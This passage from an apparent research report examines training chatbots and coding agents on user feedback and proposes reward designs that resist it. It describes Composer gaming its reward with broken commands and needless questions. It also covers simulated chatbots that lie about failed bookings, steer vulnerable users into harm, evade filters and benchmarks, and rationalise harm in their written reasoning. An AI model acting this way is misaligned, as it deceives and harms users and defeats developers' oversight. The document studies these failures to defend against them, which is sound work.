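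For each version, the team calculated separate win rates for users' conversations and for conversations held inside Meta. A win rate is how often a reward model rated the new version's response above the previous version's response to the same prompt, so 50% means no change. The team then measured breadth and depth of engagement in week-long A/B tests. Breadth is the average share of days in the test on which a user was active, and depth is the amount of activity among users who were active at all.

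| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12, from November 2024, had the highest win rate on user traffic but the worst result with users. The confidence interval for its loss of depth runs from 0.2% to 5.6%, so the decline may have been slight, but the versions before and after it did much better. Nie and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had pushed the chatbot towards unusual responses that the reward model could not score reliably. The clearest warning was the gap between Version 12's win rate on user traffic and its internal win rate, which had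 collapsed. Version 14 had almost as high a win rate on user traffic and did very well with users, but its internal win rate had not collapsed.

The paper doesn't establish that version 12 was a case of a thumbs reward failing in production. The 70.7% came from a reward model trained on annotators' choices, and "user traffic" refers to the source of the conversations. Nie and colleagues never state that the reward for version 12 included predicted thumbs-up or predicted continuation. They discuss those predictions separately, when describing a small study, and give two reasons for keeping them out of reinforcement learning: the four rating biases described earlier and the failure of version 12.

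The team may have tried user signals as a direct reward in version 12, but more probably they drew a general lesson from it. If reinforcement learning could exploit a reward built from annotations whose quality they controlled, it could more easily exploit a noisier reward with known biases. The second reading fits their diagnosis better, since the diagnosis mentions only the preference model. If that reading is right, version 12 is evidence of how a primary reward can fail without a user-feedback term to weaken it.

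The user signals would also have given little warning before version 12 disappointed real users. Predicted thumbs-up and predicted continuation generally rose from version 7 to version 12, in line with the preference model's scores.

### Why rejection sampling is a safer place for user signals

After version 12, the team used the two predictions only as extra scores for ranking candidates in rejection sampling. This limits the damage because selection can only choose among responses that an existing model has already written. If a developer picks the best of k responses to each prompt, the KL divergence from the model that wrote them is at most

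log k − (k − 1)/k

or about 0.64 for four responses and 1.84 for sixteen. The limit holds however badly the scores are biased. In reinforcement learning, each update shifts the model, and the shifted model writes the next set of candidates. Han and colleagues also chose the best of four responses at each step, but because they repeated the process during training, the model could move much further than a single selection allows.

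The protection is only partial, because a developer who repeats rejection sampling over successive versions can still accumulate a bias. Each round starts from models that the previous round helped to shape. Nie and colleagues credit the arrangement with preventing over-optimisation, and engagement recovered in versions 13 to 15. But the team also changed its annotation guidelines and training data mix after version 12, so we can't tell how much demoting the user signals contributed to the recovery.

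Another of their experiments showed that the reward does not cause every change in behaviour. The team removed all emoji from responses before the reward model scored them, so that it could not favour them. The average number of emoji per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chatbot was imitating the style of earlier messages in its training prompts, and reinforcement learning amplified this tendency.

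Live data make this more likely because the earlier messages come from previous versions of the same chatbot. It could also have contributed slightly to Meta AI's goodbyes, since the heart reward came with its own prompts. But the reward is the more likely cause, because "bye" is known to be linked to hearts.

### Coding models trained on developers' reactions

Programmers soon find out if code doesn't work, so rewards tied to such outcomes might be harder to exploit than rewards for chatting with someone about a bad day, where there is no objective test of a good reply. Cursor, the code-editor company mentioned earlier, offers two cases. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* reports that the product is now called Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026).

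The simpler case is Tab, an autocomplete model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate its reward with three numbers: 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if they reject it, and 0 if the model suggests nothing. When the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

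so it pays to make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's size and of possible edits elsewhere in the code.

After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions per request therefore stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mostly stopped making suggestions that people didn't want, which was the purpose of the reward. The Cursor team reports no gaming.

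Tab's reward has an advantage over hearts because programmers accept or reject every suggestion they are shown, and the reward penalizes unwanted ones. But a programmer can accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later, so GitHub's *The road to better completions* gives a figure for characters that programmers accepted and kept, alongside the ordinary acceptance rate.

Cursor's other model, Composer, carries out longer tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor turns users' responses into rewards. In an A/B test, Composer's edits were 2.3% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The training also produced two clear cases of reward hacking.

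The first arose because Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer issued a command in an invalid format. A failed task could earn a negative reward, but a discarded example earned nothing, so training favoured broken commands on tasks that Composer was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures.

In the second case, Composer avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad one −1 and a question 0. If Composer has a 40% chance of success, the edit has an expected reward of −0.2, so the question scores better. A question is sometimes the right response, but Cursor's reward never penalized further questions, however many Composer asked. The rate of edits fell sharply until the team noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

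Nearly the same incentive improved Tab, but Tab is an autocomplete model and should stay silent when it is unsure, because nobody has asked it for anything. A programmer who gives Composer a task expects an attempt. Neither the edit-based reward nor Meta AI's reward for hearts measured whether the user needed to be asked a question. Training on edits made Composer ask too many, whereas training on hearts halved the number of follow-up questions Meta AI asked.

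Models can also game signals tied to task outcomes, even when no live users are involved. Cursor reports that Composer 2.5, a later model, found unexpected ways to exploit synthetic coding tasks in which automated tests supplied the reward.

Composer's two hacks were easier to diagnose and repair than a drift towards flattery, because they exploited the way Cursor recorded failures and didn't depend on making programmers feel satisfied with bad work. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training has a built-in defence, because people trying to get something done are less forgiving than a benchmark, and each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report. That works only if users recognise the failure. A programmer whose agent keeps asking questions can see that the code hasn't changed, but someone who receives a warm, mistaken answer may have no reason to complain and may well leave a heart.

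## Can a model learn to manipulate the people who rate it?

Cursor caught one of Composer's reward hacks because its monitoring showed that the model was editing less code. Reward hacking would be harder to catch if a model earned good ratings by influencing the person who gives them, for instance by hiding a failure or encouraging a bad decision that the user already wants to make. In simulations, Williams and colleagues found that chatbots trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings learned to do both. Their experiment is the most direct test of this so far, but it was done in 2024 with small models, mainly a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

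### How the simulation worked

The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 130,000 opening situations, so that no situation came up twice in a run. In each round of training, the chatbot replied to thousands of these, and a second model played the user and rated every reply from 1 to 10. The score was an average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the second model gave to each, so a reply with equal chances of an 8 and a 9 scored 8.5.

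The highest-scoring sixteenth of the conversations then count as thumbs-up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down, so 160 conversations yield ten of each. The rest are not used in training. KTO, which learns directly from such labels, updates the chatbot, and the new version holds the next round of conversations. The loop repeats until the ratings stop rising. The researchers ranked conversations this way because the models playing users were very bad at giving ratings only occasionally, as real users do.

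Ranking makes the feedback tidier than in a live product. Every round produces the same number of labels, and a reply can get a thumbs-down just because other replies scored higher.

### What the chatbots learned

Williams and colleagues call a user "gameable" if a chatbot can win their approval by harmful means. At first they made all the simulated users gameable. The original Llama model had been safety-trained and behaved well almost everywhere, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings they built.

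In the therapy setting, users describe a temptation such as gambling, theft or violence and hope the chatbot will approve. The chatbot learned to approve, sometimes adding practical tips. One simulated pharmacist wanted to sell medication from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to keep anyone from noticing the missing stock.

In the booking setting, the chatbot tries to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event with a tool that always fails. The user can't see the tool's output and tends to give low ratings to replies that mention an error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. At other times it acted as if it had never tried to book, or discouraged the user from taking the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

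In the advice setting, simulated users are undecided about a risky step such as taking up smoking or neglecting their medication. Another model predicts whether they take it, and users who take it report a good experience, which can raise their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users took the harmful step much more often. In the political setting, Llama already tended to side with the user before training, and afterwards it agreed with even the most extreme views.

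Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful, although the researchers spent less effort tuning their training. GPT-4o-mini judged most of the harm, so the harm rates depend partly on its judgement. In the advice setting, the researchers instead counted how often users took the harmful step.

### Targeting a small minority

Few people in a real therapy conversation would reward a chatbot for recommending theft, so the researchers split the therapy users into two groups. Gameable users still wanted approval, while the others gave high ratings to a chatbot that told them to stop. The chatbot also received notes about each user, similar to ChatGPT's memory. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

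Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while advising everyone else sensibly. It gave them about as much harmful advice as it did in runs where gameable users were far more common.

The researchers illustrate the difference with a restaurant owner who has been off methamphetamine for three days, is too tired to work, and asks whether a small dose would get him through the week. The chatbot told him to take the drug when the notes described him as dependent on its guidance, but suggested exercise or meditation when the only change was that the notes described him as willing to examine how his addiction affected his family.

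A chatbot can raise its average rating by targeting gameable users. Suppose these users rate encouragement 9 and caution 3, while everyone else does the reverse. If 2% of users are gameable, encouraging everyone gets an average rating of 3.12, and cautioning everyone gets 8.88. A chatbot that can't tell the groups apart therefore gets the highest average by always being cautious. If it can tell them apart, it can get a 9 from every user by encouraging the gameable ones and cautioning the rest, however small the minority is.

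In a post about the experiment, Williams and colleagues argue that the number of gameable examples probably matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up less than 5% of its training data. If a product collected a million rated conversations, 2% would be 20,000 examples, which could be enough to learn from.

The labelling method may have made the gameable 2% of users easier to learn from. Early in training, when the chatbot still cautions everyone, these users give the lowest ratings. If the ranking pools all users, the 2% would all fall in the bottom sixteenth and supply about a third of the thumbs-down labels. In a live product, their share could be higher or lower, depending on how often they click.

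The cue doesn't have to describe a weakness. In another test, the notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, and the chatbot learned to give harmful advice to those who liked red. It learned this faster than it had with notes about gullibility, perhaps because a model is initially more careful with someone described as gullible. When the researchers removed the notes and made the opening messages hard to tell apart, the chatbot struggled to distinguish the groups in a single exchange but had no trouble with two.

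The researchers also gave both groups identical openings, so only a user's later messages could show which group they were in. The chatbot then made many mistakes. 75% of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, as were 20% of those with other users. Half the users in these follow-up tests were gameable. If gameable users were rare, uncertainty about which group a user was in should make the chatbot more cautious, because encouragement would usually earn a low rating.

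### Why ratings and benchmarks look normal

In the calculation above, targeting raises the average rating from 8.88 to 9, so a developer watching the average would see a slight improvement. Harmful replies would also be rare. If a tenth of a product's conversations resembled the therapy setting, only 0.2% of all conversations would involve a gameable user receiving harmful advice.

Standard safety benchmarks did little better. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy tests from the 2023 paper led by Mrinank Sharma. One checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different answer. The other checks whether it praises a poem or argument more when the user claims to like it. A third benchmark measures how often a model completes a sentence with toxic language.

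Training often had little effect on these scores, even when every user in training was gameable. With 2% gameable users, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original. In the advice setting, measured sycophancy fell while the harmful behaviour increased.

The harmful behaviour spread beyond the situations used in training. A chatbot trained only in the advice setting also lied consistently about failed bookings. The benchmarks probably missed the problem because quiz questions and unfinished sentences contain none of the cues that trigger it. In reply to a reader, the researchers guessed that adding a gameable user's traits to the benchmark prompts would reveal much more sycophancy, but they had not yet tried it.

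### Why safety data and filtering often failed

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. They used the HH-RLHF comparisons and a similar public set, PKU-SafeRLHF, and labelled the preferred responses good and the rejected ones bad. This did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. But it did improve the benchmark scores, so a developer could have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

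One likely explanation is that the two kinds of data did not conflict. The model learned how to answer general requests from the safety data and how to answer people with particular traits from the simulated ratings, so a model that can recognise those traits can fit both kinds of data.

The second approach used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. Some versions used a short instruction and others a long list of principles. One scored harm from 1 to 5 and rejected anything above 2, and another kept the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was consistently the best, and using the last two together didn't combine their benefits.

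In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking. This may be worse for the developer, because users who are persuaded not to travel may never learn that the tool failed, while those falsely told they have a ticket eventually find out. The researchers had given the filter the tool's output and specified that hiding errors was deceptive, but it still let much of this behaviour through.

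In the therapy and political settings, by contrast, the filter recognised most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot became harmful anyway. Suppose one reply tells a gambler to stop, and another says the same but adds that the urge is understandable. Both are harmless and pass the filter, but the gambler prefers the second. Training then favours sympathy for the urge, and in the next round some replies are slightly more sympathetic. In the therapy setting, the filter eventually rejected almost every conversation.

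This result suggests that deleting bad examples may not make user ratings safe to train on. If the remaining ratings consistently favour the slightly worse of two acceptable answers, the model can extrapolate to answers that the filter would have rejected.

### Distorted reasoning

The researchers also asked a chatbot trained in the therapy setting, where 10% of users were gameable, to write out its reasoning before replying. Training had not involved written reasoning, but it still changed the reasoning the chatbot wrote, which almost always defended the harmful advice as good for the user.

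According to the notes in an extreme test, thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user. In one trace, the model concluded that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". It advised against the drug in only one of 20 replies. The researchers call this pattern "RL-induced motivated reasoning", by analogy with people who find arguments for what they already want to do. Traces that openly described exploiting a user's weakness were rare.

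A developer who searched the traces for hostile plans would therefore miss most of the harmful cases. But the traces are weak evidence of what caused the behaviour, because a model's written reasoning may not match the computation that produces its answer. The instructions also told the chatbot to keep asking why it had each goal until it reached the root of its motivation, which encourages elaborate justifications. The researchers read examples and did not measure how common each kind of reasoning was.

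### How much does the simulation show about real products?

Models playing users, not real people, rated these replies. Williams and colleagues told the model playing a gameable overspender that the user would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend, and the one playing a traveller that the user disliked errors. They also told the booking chatbot in its prompt that users would not learn of an error unless it mentioned one. It is therefore unsurprising that training moved towards approval and concealment. The results are more informative about how quickly training overcame the original safety training, how precisely it targeted a minority of users, and how poorly the remedies worked.

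The researchers accept that some of the settings are unrealistic, since booking tools don't always fail and harmful choices don't reliably lead to good experiences. They say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. They also argue that the 2% result makes the realism of the average user less important, because a few real users rewarding harmful answers is enough. Users may do so because they want validation, because the harm comes later, or because they can't see what the chatbot did.

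A test with real people would have been expensive and, with these subjects, ethically difficult. The researchers instead cite Wen and colleagues, who found in 2024 that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead annotators about factual and coding questions. Annotators should be harder to exploit than users, because the model usually has no information about the particular annotator who will judge it. It can learn what sways annotators in general but can't adapt to one person's weaknesses. This is an advantage of basing the primary reward on annotators' judgements.

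Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something dangerous involved chatbots from some of the few companies publicly known to optimise for user feedback. One was Chai Research, whose reward model for continued conversation was described earlier. They suggest that this training could have contributed, but they have no evidence about its effect in those cases.

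The most important difference from OpenAI's update is that user ratings were the only reward, whereas in a product like ChatGPT they would compete with a primary reward. For the ideal policy described earlier, training weighs the rewards separately for each prompt, which includes any information the chatbot has about the user. A primary reward that scored encouraging drug use far below urging caution would therefore protect the gameable 2% of users as well as everyone else.

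That protection works only if the primary reward penalises the harm. The filter caught open encouragement of theft but often missed a chatbot that talked travellers out of their plans, and a reward model could miss the same kind of case. In Anthropic's test, described earlier, a preference model barely discouraged disempowering replies. The simulation therefore can't show how large a user-feedback term would have to be to cause targeted manipulation, but it suggests that subtle forms would appear first.

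The simulation may also understate some risks. The researchers chose KTO as a stand-in for stronger methods, and with KTO new behaviour arises only through random variation in the chatbot's replies. A simpler method that imitated the best-rated replies gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably. The researchers also tried rewarding conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harm was not significantly greater than with one or two turns. Whether a chatbot would learn to build up influence over weeks remains untested.

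### Training for an audience's approval

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied a related kind of feedback, in which models compete for an audience. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different biographies, who compared two messages and chose one. El and Zou then fine-tuned each model on the winning messages. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

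The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. It also pairs 4.9% more votes with 22.3% more disinformation in elections, and those figures come from different models. The table gives matched results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original minus 50%, in percentage points, and the last two columns show the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged.

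| Task and fault | Model | Gain | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

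In the sales test of 1,024 products, Llama made only about three or four more misleading pitches, which could easily be chance. The increase in Qwen's disinformation on social media, from about 17 posts to 49, is more convincing evidence. Llama's disinformation fell on the same task, so competition for approval does not always make a model less truthful.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and other demographic details. Misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still increased on average, but election disinformation did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The effect on honesty therefore depends on who gives the feedback. The gain in appeal carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

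### Later tests

No published study seems to have repeated the experiments on training with thumbs ratings using a frontier model. The closest experiments since 2024 again train small models on simulated people. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant on 20,000 interactions with simulated users. It became more dishonest when only 10% of those users were biased. This agrees with the finding that a minority can have a large effect, but Hu and colleagues measured general dishonesty, not whether the assistant singled out the biased users.

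*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports a more detailed test, based on records of historical trials at London's Old Bailey. A Qwen3 model with 4 or 8 billion parameters played the prosecutor and tried to persuade a simulated juror to convict, using a fixed list of evidence. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the only reward was the change in the juror's belief.

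A sceptical juror began at a 10% chance of conviction. The smaller model raised this to 59% on average before training and to 96% after 100 training steps. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also fabricated more when they later played an estate agent or a nutritionist, roles they had not been trained in. Logical arguments were also linked to larger changes in belief, so honest persuasion earned reward too, but the reward did not favour it over fabrication.

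Later versions of the model were also worse at recognising invented evidence when the researchers asked about it. Some of the fabrication may therefore have been error rather than deceit, which makes it harder to rely on the model's own account of its behaviour. Combining guidance on acceptable strategies, a few honest demonstrations and a penalty for misconduct gave the best balance between persuasion and honesty. The penalty directly opposes what the audience rewards, much as a primary reward should. But Wei and colleagues rewarded changes of belief, not approval, so we can't use their results to set the weight of a thumbs term.

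*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models for manipulation prompted by instructions rather than learned in training. It gave 15 models a hidden business goal, such as persuading an airline customer to accept a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. Fourteen pursued the goal, and 12 used the customer's distress or money troubles to argue for it. The fifteenth, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies, while the three Gemini models did so in 86.5% to 91.4% when given a plain instruction.

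These results show that many recent models can already turn a disclosed weakness into a sales argument, so training on ratings would not have to teach them that skill from scratch. They don't show that training on ratings would lead models to use it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Jiang et al., 2026) tested participants in Britain, the United States and India on questions of policy, finance and health. It found that how often a model tried to manipulate people did not reliably predict how well it succeeded.

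In an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, people took advice from GPT-4o while it followed a hidden objective. Their odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated GPT-4o as helpful.

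## Which changes to training could protect the primary reward?

People can rate a chatbot as helpful while it steers them towards a worse choice, so developers can't rely on ratings to reveal the harm from training on them. Filtering conversations and mixing in ordinary safety data often failed in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. Other proposals change how ratings enter the reward, when users give them, or whether they enter the reward at all.

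The running example of the weak business plan allows a rough comparison of these proposals. The base policy flatters the user 20% of the time. Training on the primary reward alone cuts this to 3.3%, and adding a user-feedback term with a weight of 1.5 raises it to 40%. The table shows what that 40% would become under each change if every reward model and detector worked perfectly, and lists the most realistic test of each approach so far.

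| Change | Flattery | Most realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the user weight to 0.5 | 8.4% | Live A/B test |
| Count the user term only when the primary reward is high | 3.3% | None |
| Require the primary reward to average at least 0.95 | 5% | Offline training, judged by people |
| Subtract 0.5 for agreement | 20% | Offline selection of responses |
| Subtract 1.5 for agreement | 3.3% | Offline selection of responses |
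| Collect ratings after users know the outcome | 0.2% | 200 paid participants |
| Use ratings only to find faults | 3.3% | Live releases, no controlled comparison |
| Halve the strength of optimisation | 29% | Live releases, no controlled comparison |

### A smaller weight

Lowering the weight on user ratings is the simplest change, and the only one tested live with nothing else varied. In the Meta AI experiment, Han and colleagues preferred the moderate weight of 0.1 on predicted hearts and found that testing a range of weights was effective at limiting over-optimisation. This smaller weight reduced the side effects but did not remove them.

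A developer can test only a few weights because each one requires its own training run. Each of Meta's runs occupied 256 high-end processors for one to two days, or roughly 6,000 to 12,000 processor-hours. The best weight may also change when the classifier does. If next month's classifier produces scores that vary twice as much, the same weight will have twice the influence.

A sweep also protects only what the developer measures. Without a test of sycophancy, Meta could not have used its sweep to identify and reject weights that made the chatbot more sycophantic. Another limit is that the same weight has to work for every prompt. In the running example, flattery stays below 5% as long as the user weight is under about 0.22. On a prompt where the base policy flatters half the time, training on the primary reward alone still leaves flattery at 12%, so no positive user weight would keep it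 below 5%.

### Counting approval only above a threshold

Han and colleagues suggest a different way of combining the rewards, in which hearts count only if the response is already helpful. In the simplest version, with a threshold t,

R = r_primary + w·r_user, if r_primary ≥ t

R = r_primary, otherwise

They expect this to stop the repeated goodbyes. A helpfulness model should rate a farewell as acceptable when the user is clearly leaving, but not when it comes in reply to every message.

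With a threshold of 0.5 in the running example, the flattering answer scores 0 on the primary reward, so it loses its bonus for pleasing the user. The candid answer passes but earns no bonus, so the totals are the same as without ratings and flattery returns to 3.3%. The ratings can still help when some answers are both candid and kind. If these make up 5% of the base policy's answers, as before, the conditional reward raises their share to 56% and cuts flattery to 1.5%. An ordinary sum with the same weights raises their share to 44%, but flattery is 24%.

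The conditional reward is the most attractive way to keep ratings in the reward, but Han and colleagues left it to future work, and it relies heavily on the primary reward being accurate. If the primary reward model mistakes one flattering answer in ten for a candid one, training on the primary reward alone still holds flattery to about 5%. Under the conditional reward, flattery rises to 35%, because the misjudged answers pass the threshold and receive the full bonus. Training would then reinforce the flattery that the primary reward model fails to recognise.

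The threshold also enforces only a minimum standard. A softened answer that scores 0.6 on the primary reward and pleases the user would receive 2.1 in total, compared with 1 for the fully candid answer. Raising the threshold helps, but it is unclear where to set it, because scores for different prompts are not on a common scale. In Meta's character chatbots, a fixed threshold would have excluded users' ratings mainly in long conversations, which tended to score lower. A developer could instead compare each response with others to the same prompt and count ratings only for, say, the better half.

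A conditional reward would require both helpfulness and heart scores for the same response. Meta AI's training would need another change to provide them, because its helpfulness, safety and heart rewards each had their own prompts, so the helpfulness model did not score responses to the heart prompts.

### Turning the primary reward into a constraint

When a developer uses fixed reward weights, the resulting behaviour can vary. With a constraint, the developer instead sets a standard for behaviour, and training adjusts a reward weight until the model meets it.

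In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to harmful responses. They trained a reward model on human judgements of helpfulness and a cost model on separate human judgements of harmlessness. Training maximises the average reward, with the usual KL penalty, while using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the average cost below a set limit. The multiplier is a weight on the cost that rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls, though never below zero, while it is within the limit.

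The method extends to several rewards. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives fixed weights to the "soft" objectives and a multiplier to each hard constraint. A developer could treat users' ratings as a soft objective and the primary reward as a constraint:

R = w·r_user + μ·r_primary

μ ← max(0, μ + η·(target − average r_primary))

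Here μ is the multiplier and η sets how fast it changes. In the running example, a target of 0.95 for the primary reward allows 5% flattery. With μ starting at 1, flattery is 40% and the primary reward averages 0.60. If η is 1 and the policy adapts fully after each update, the first update raises μ to 1.35 and cuts flattery to 25%, and the second cuts it to 18%. μ settles at 2.28, where flattery is 5%. If the developer later doubles the user weight to 3, μ rises to 3.78 and flattery is still 5%. Adjusting the multiplier in this way would prevent the kind of weakening that OpenAI described.

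The evidence comes from other pairs of rewards. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds, and human evaluators found it both more helpful and less harmful. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) comes closer to protecting a primary reward, because it maximised a safety score while requiring a minimum level of helpfulness. The starting policy fell 0.24 points short of the minimum, and training cut the shortfall to almost zero on both the 74,000 training examples and 7,000 new ones. The safety score also rose. But the policy only had to choose between two existing responses to each prompt. Learned reward models supplied all the scores, so the result shows that the balancing works but not whether people would prefer the responses.

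A constraint can also limit the user term itself. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) studied rewards that combine several reward models, each of which is useful only up to a certain score. The paper found that these limits shift when the component rewards are correlated, so a developer can't safely find each one separately. Its method uses multipliers to keep every component within its useful range. For Meta AI, such a method might stop rewarding predicted hearts once the classifier's average score reached 0.026, the moderate model's level, keeping it below the aggressive model's 0.029.

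The developer first has to find the point where a reward stops being useful. In a later reimplementation, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) did this by training models without a KL penalty and comparing their reward scores with scores from a more trusted "gold" reward model. It repeated this several times and kept the most cautious estimate. Developers have no such gold model for a user's long-term interests.

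In the same reimplementation, the multipliers stayed high long after the model had met its constraints, because the smooth function that the original method used to keep them between −1 and 1 made them respond slowly. Clipping them at −1 and 1 worked better. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) calls Safe RLHF more complex and unstable than ordinary training, since the policy and the multiplier change at the same time.

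The released model may also violate the constraint. According to *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the usual theory guarantees only that the constraint holds on average over the policies produced during training, while a developer releases a single model. The paper proposes a fixed-weight penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. In the running example, any weight above 2.28 would hold flattery at 5%, but the developer would have to know that number beforehand, which brings back the problem of choosing a weight. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) instead requires the trained model to satisfy the limit with high probability.

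Even then, the limit usually applies to an average over users. Suppose a developer allows harmful advice in at most 1% of conversations, and 2% of users are gameable. A chatbot that gave harmful advice only to half of those gameable users would stay within the limit. Separate limits for vulnerable groups or sensitive subjects would help, if the developer could identify those groups and subjects.

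A constraint also limits only the behaviour that its reward model scores. A cost model trained to recognise dangerous instructions might give a low cost to praise for a bad business plan, so either the constraint has to cover sycophancy explicitly or the primary reward has to penalise it.

Some constraints don't require retraining. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method that applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates its answer. This could let a developer tighten a limit soon after discovering a problem.

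### A penalty for agreement

If the fear is that users reward agreement with false beliefs, a developer can subtract something from the reward whenever the model agrees with one. Shapira and colleagues work out how much to subtract. Let A(x, y) be 1 if the response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The corrected reward is

r_corrected(x, y) = r(x, y) − μ(x)·A(x, y)

on prompts that express a false belief, and r(x, y) on all others. The penalty is

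μ(x) = max{0, (1/β)·log(m₁ / m₀)}

where m₁ is the average of e^(β·r) over the base policy's agreeing responses and m₀ is the same average over its correcting ones. This penalty is again a Lagrange multiplier, for the constraint that training must not make agreement more common than it was in the base policy. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that satisfy the constraint, the resulting one stays closest to what training would have produced without it. It therefore changes as little else as possible.

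In the running example, we can treat flattery as agreement with the user's false belief that the plan is good. With a user weight of 1.5, the flattering answer has a total reward of 1.5 and the candid answer has 1. Since β is 2, m₁ is e³ and m₀ is e², so the penalty is ½·log(e³/e²), or 0.5. Subtracting it from the flattering answer's reward gives both answers a total of 1, so training leaves flattery at the base rate of 20%.

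That is far from the 3.3% that the primary reward achieves alone. Restoring that rate takes a penalty of 1.5, which is enough to cancel the whole user term. The formula can also give a penalty of zero when the user term is weakening the primary reward's effect. With a user weight of 0.5, flattery rises from 3.3% to 8.4%, but μ is zero because flattery is still below 20%. Shapira and colleagues set out to stop training from amplifying sycophancy, and their formula does that. A developer who wants to preserve an improvement made by the primary reward needs a stricter constraint, such as a limit on agreement based on a model trained without the user term.

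Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation and might not generalise to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore offer a version with one penalty for all prompts that express false beliefs. This prevents agreement from rising on average, but the penalty will be too large for some prompts and too small for others. They describe their analysis of the remedy as theoretical and have not measured how much a minimal penalty preserves compared with a cruder one.

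The best experimental support, which predates the theory, comes from *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024). The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a neural network's internal activations, on a reward model's activations as it scored about 400 sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers. Opinion examples alone would have taught the probe to penalise all agreement, so they added factual examples in which agreeing with a correct user did not count as sycophancy. They then subtracted the probe's score from the reward, scaling the score so that it varied about three-quarters as much as the reward.

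To test the penalty, researchers had a language model comment on 300 poems, with the user claiming to like or dislike each one. The model wrote up to 32 comments for each poem, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one. They measured how much more often the comments were unusually positive when the user liked the poem than when the user disliked it. As the number of candidate comments grew, this gap widened with the ordinary reward and narrowed with the penalty.

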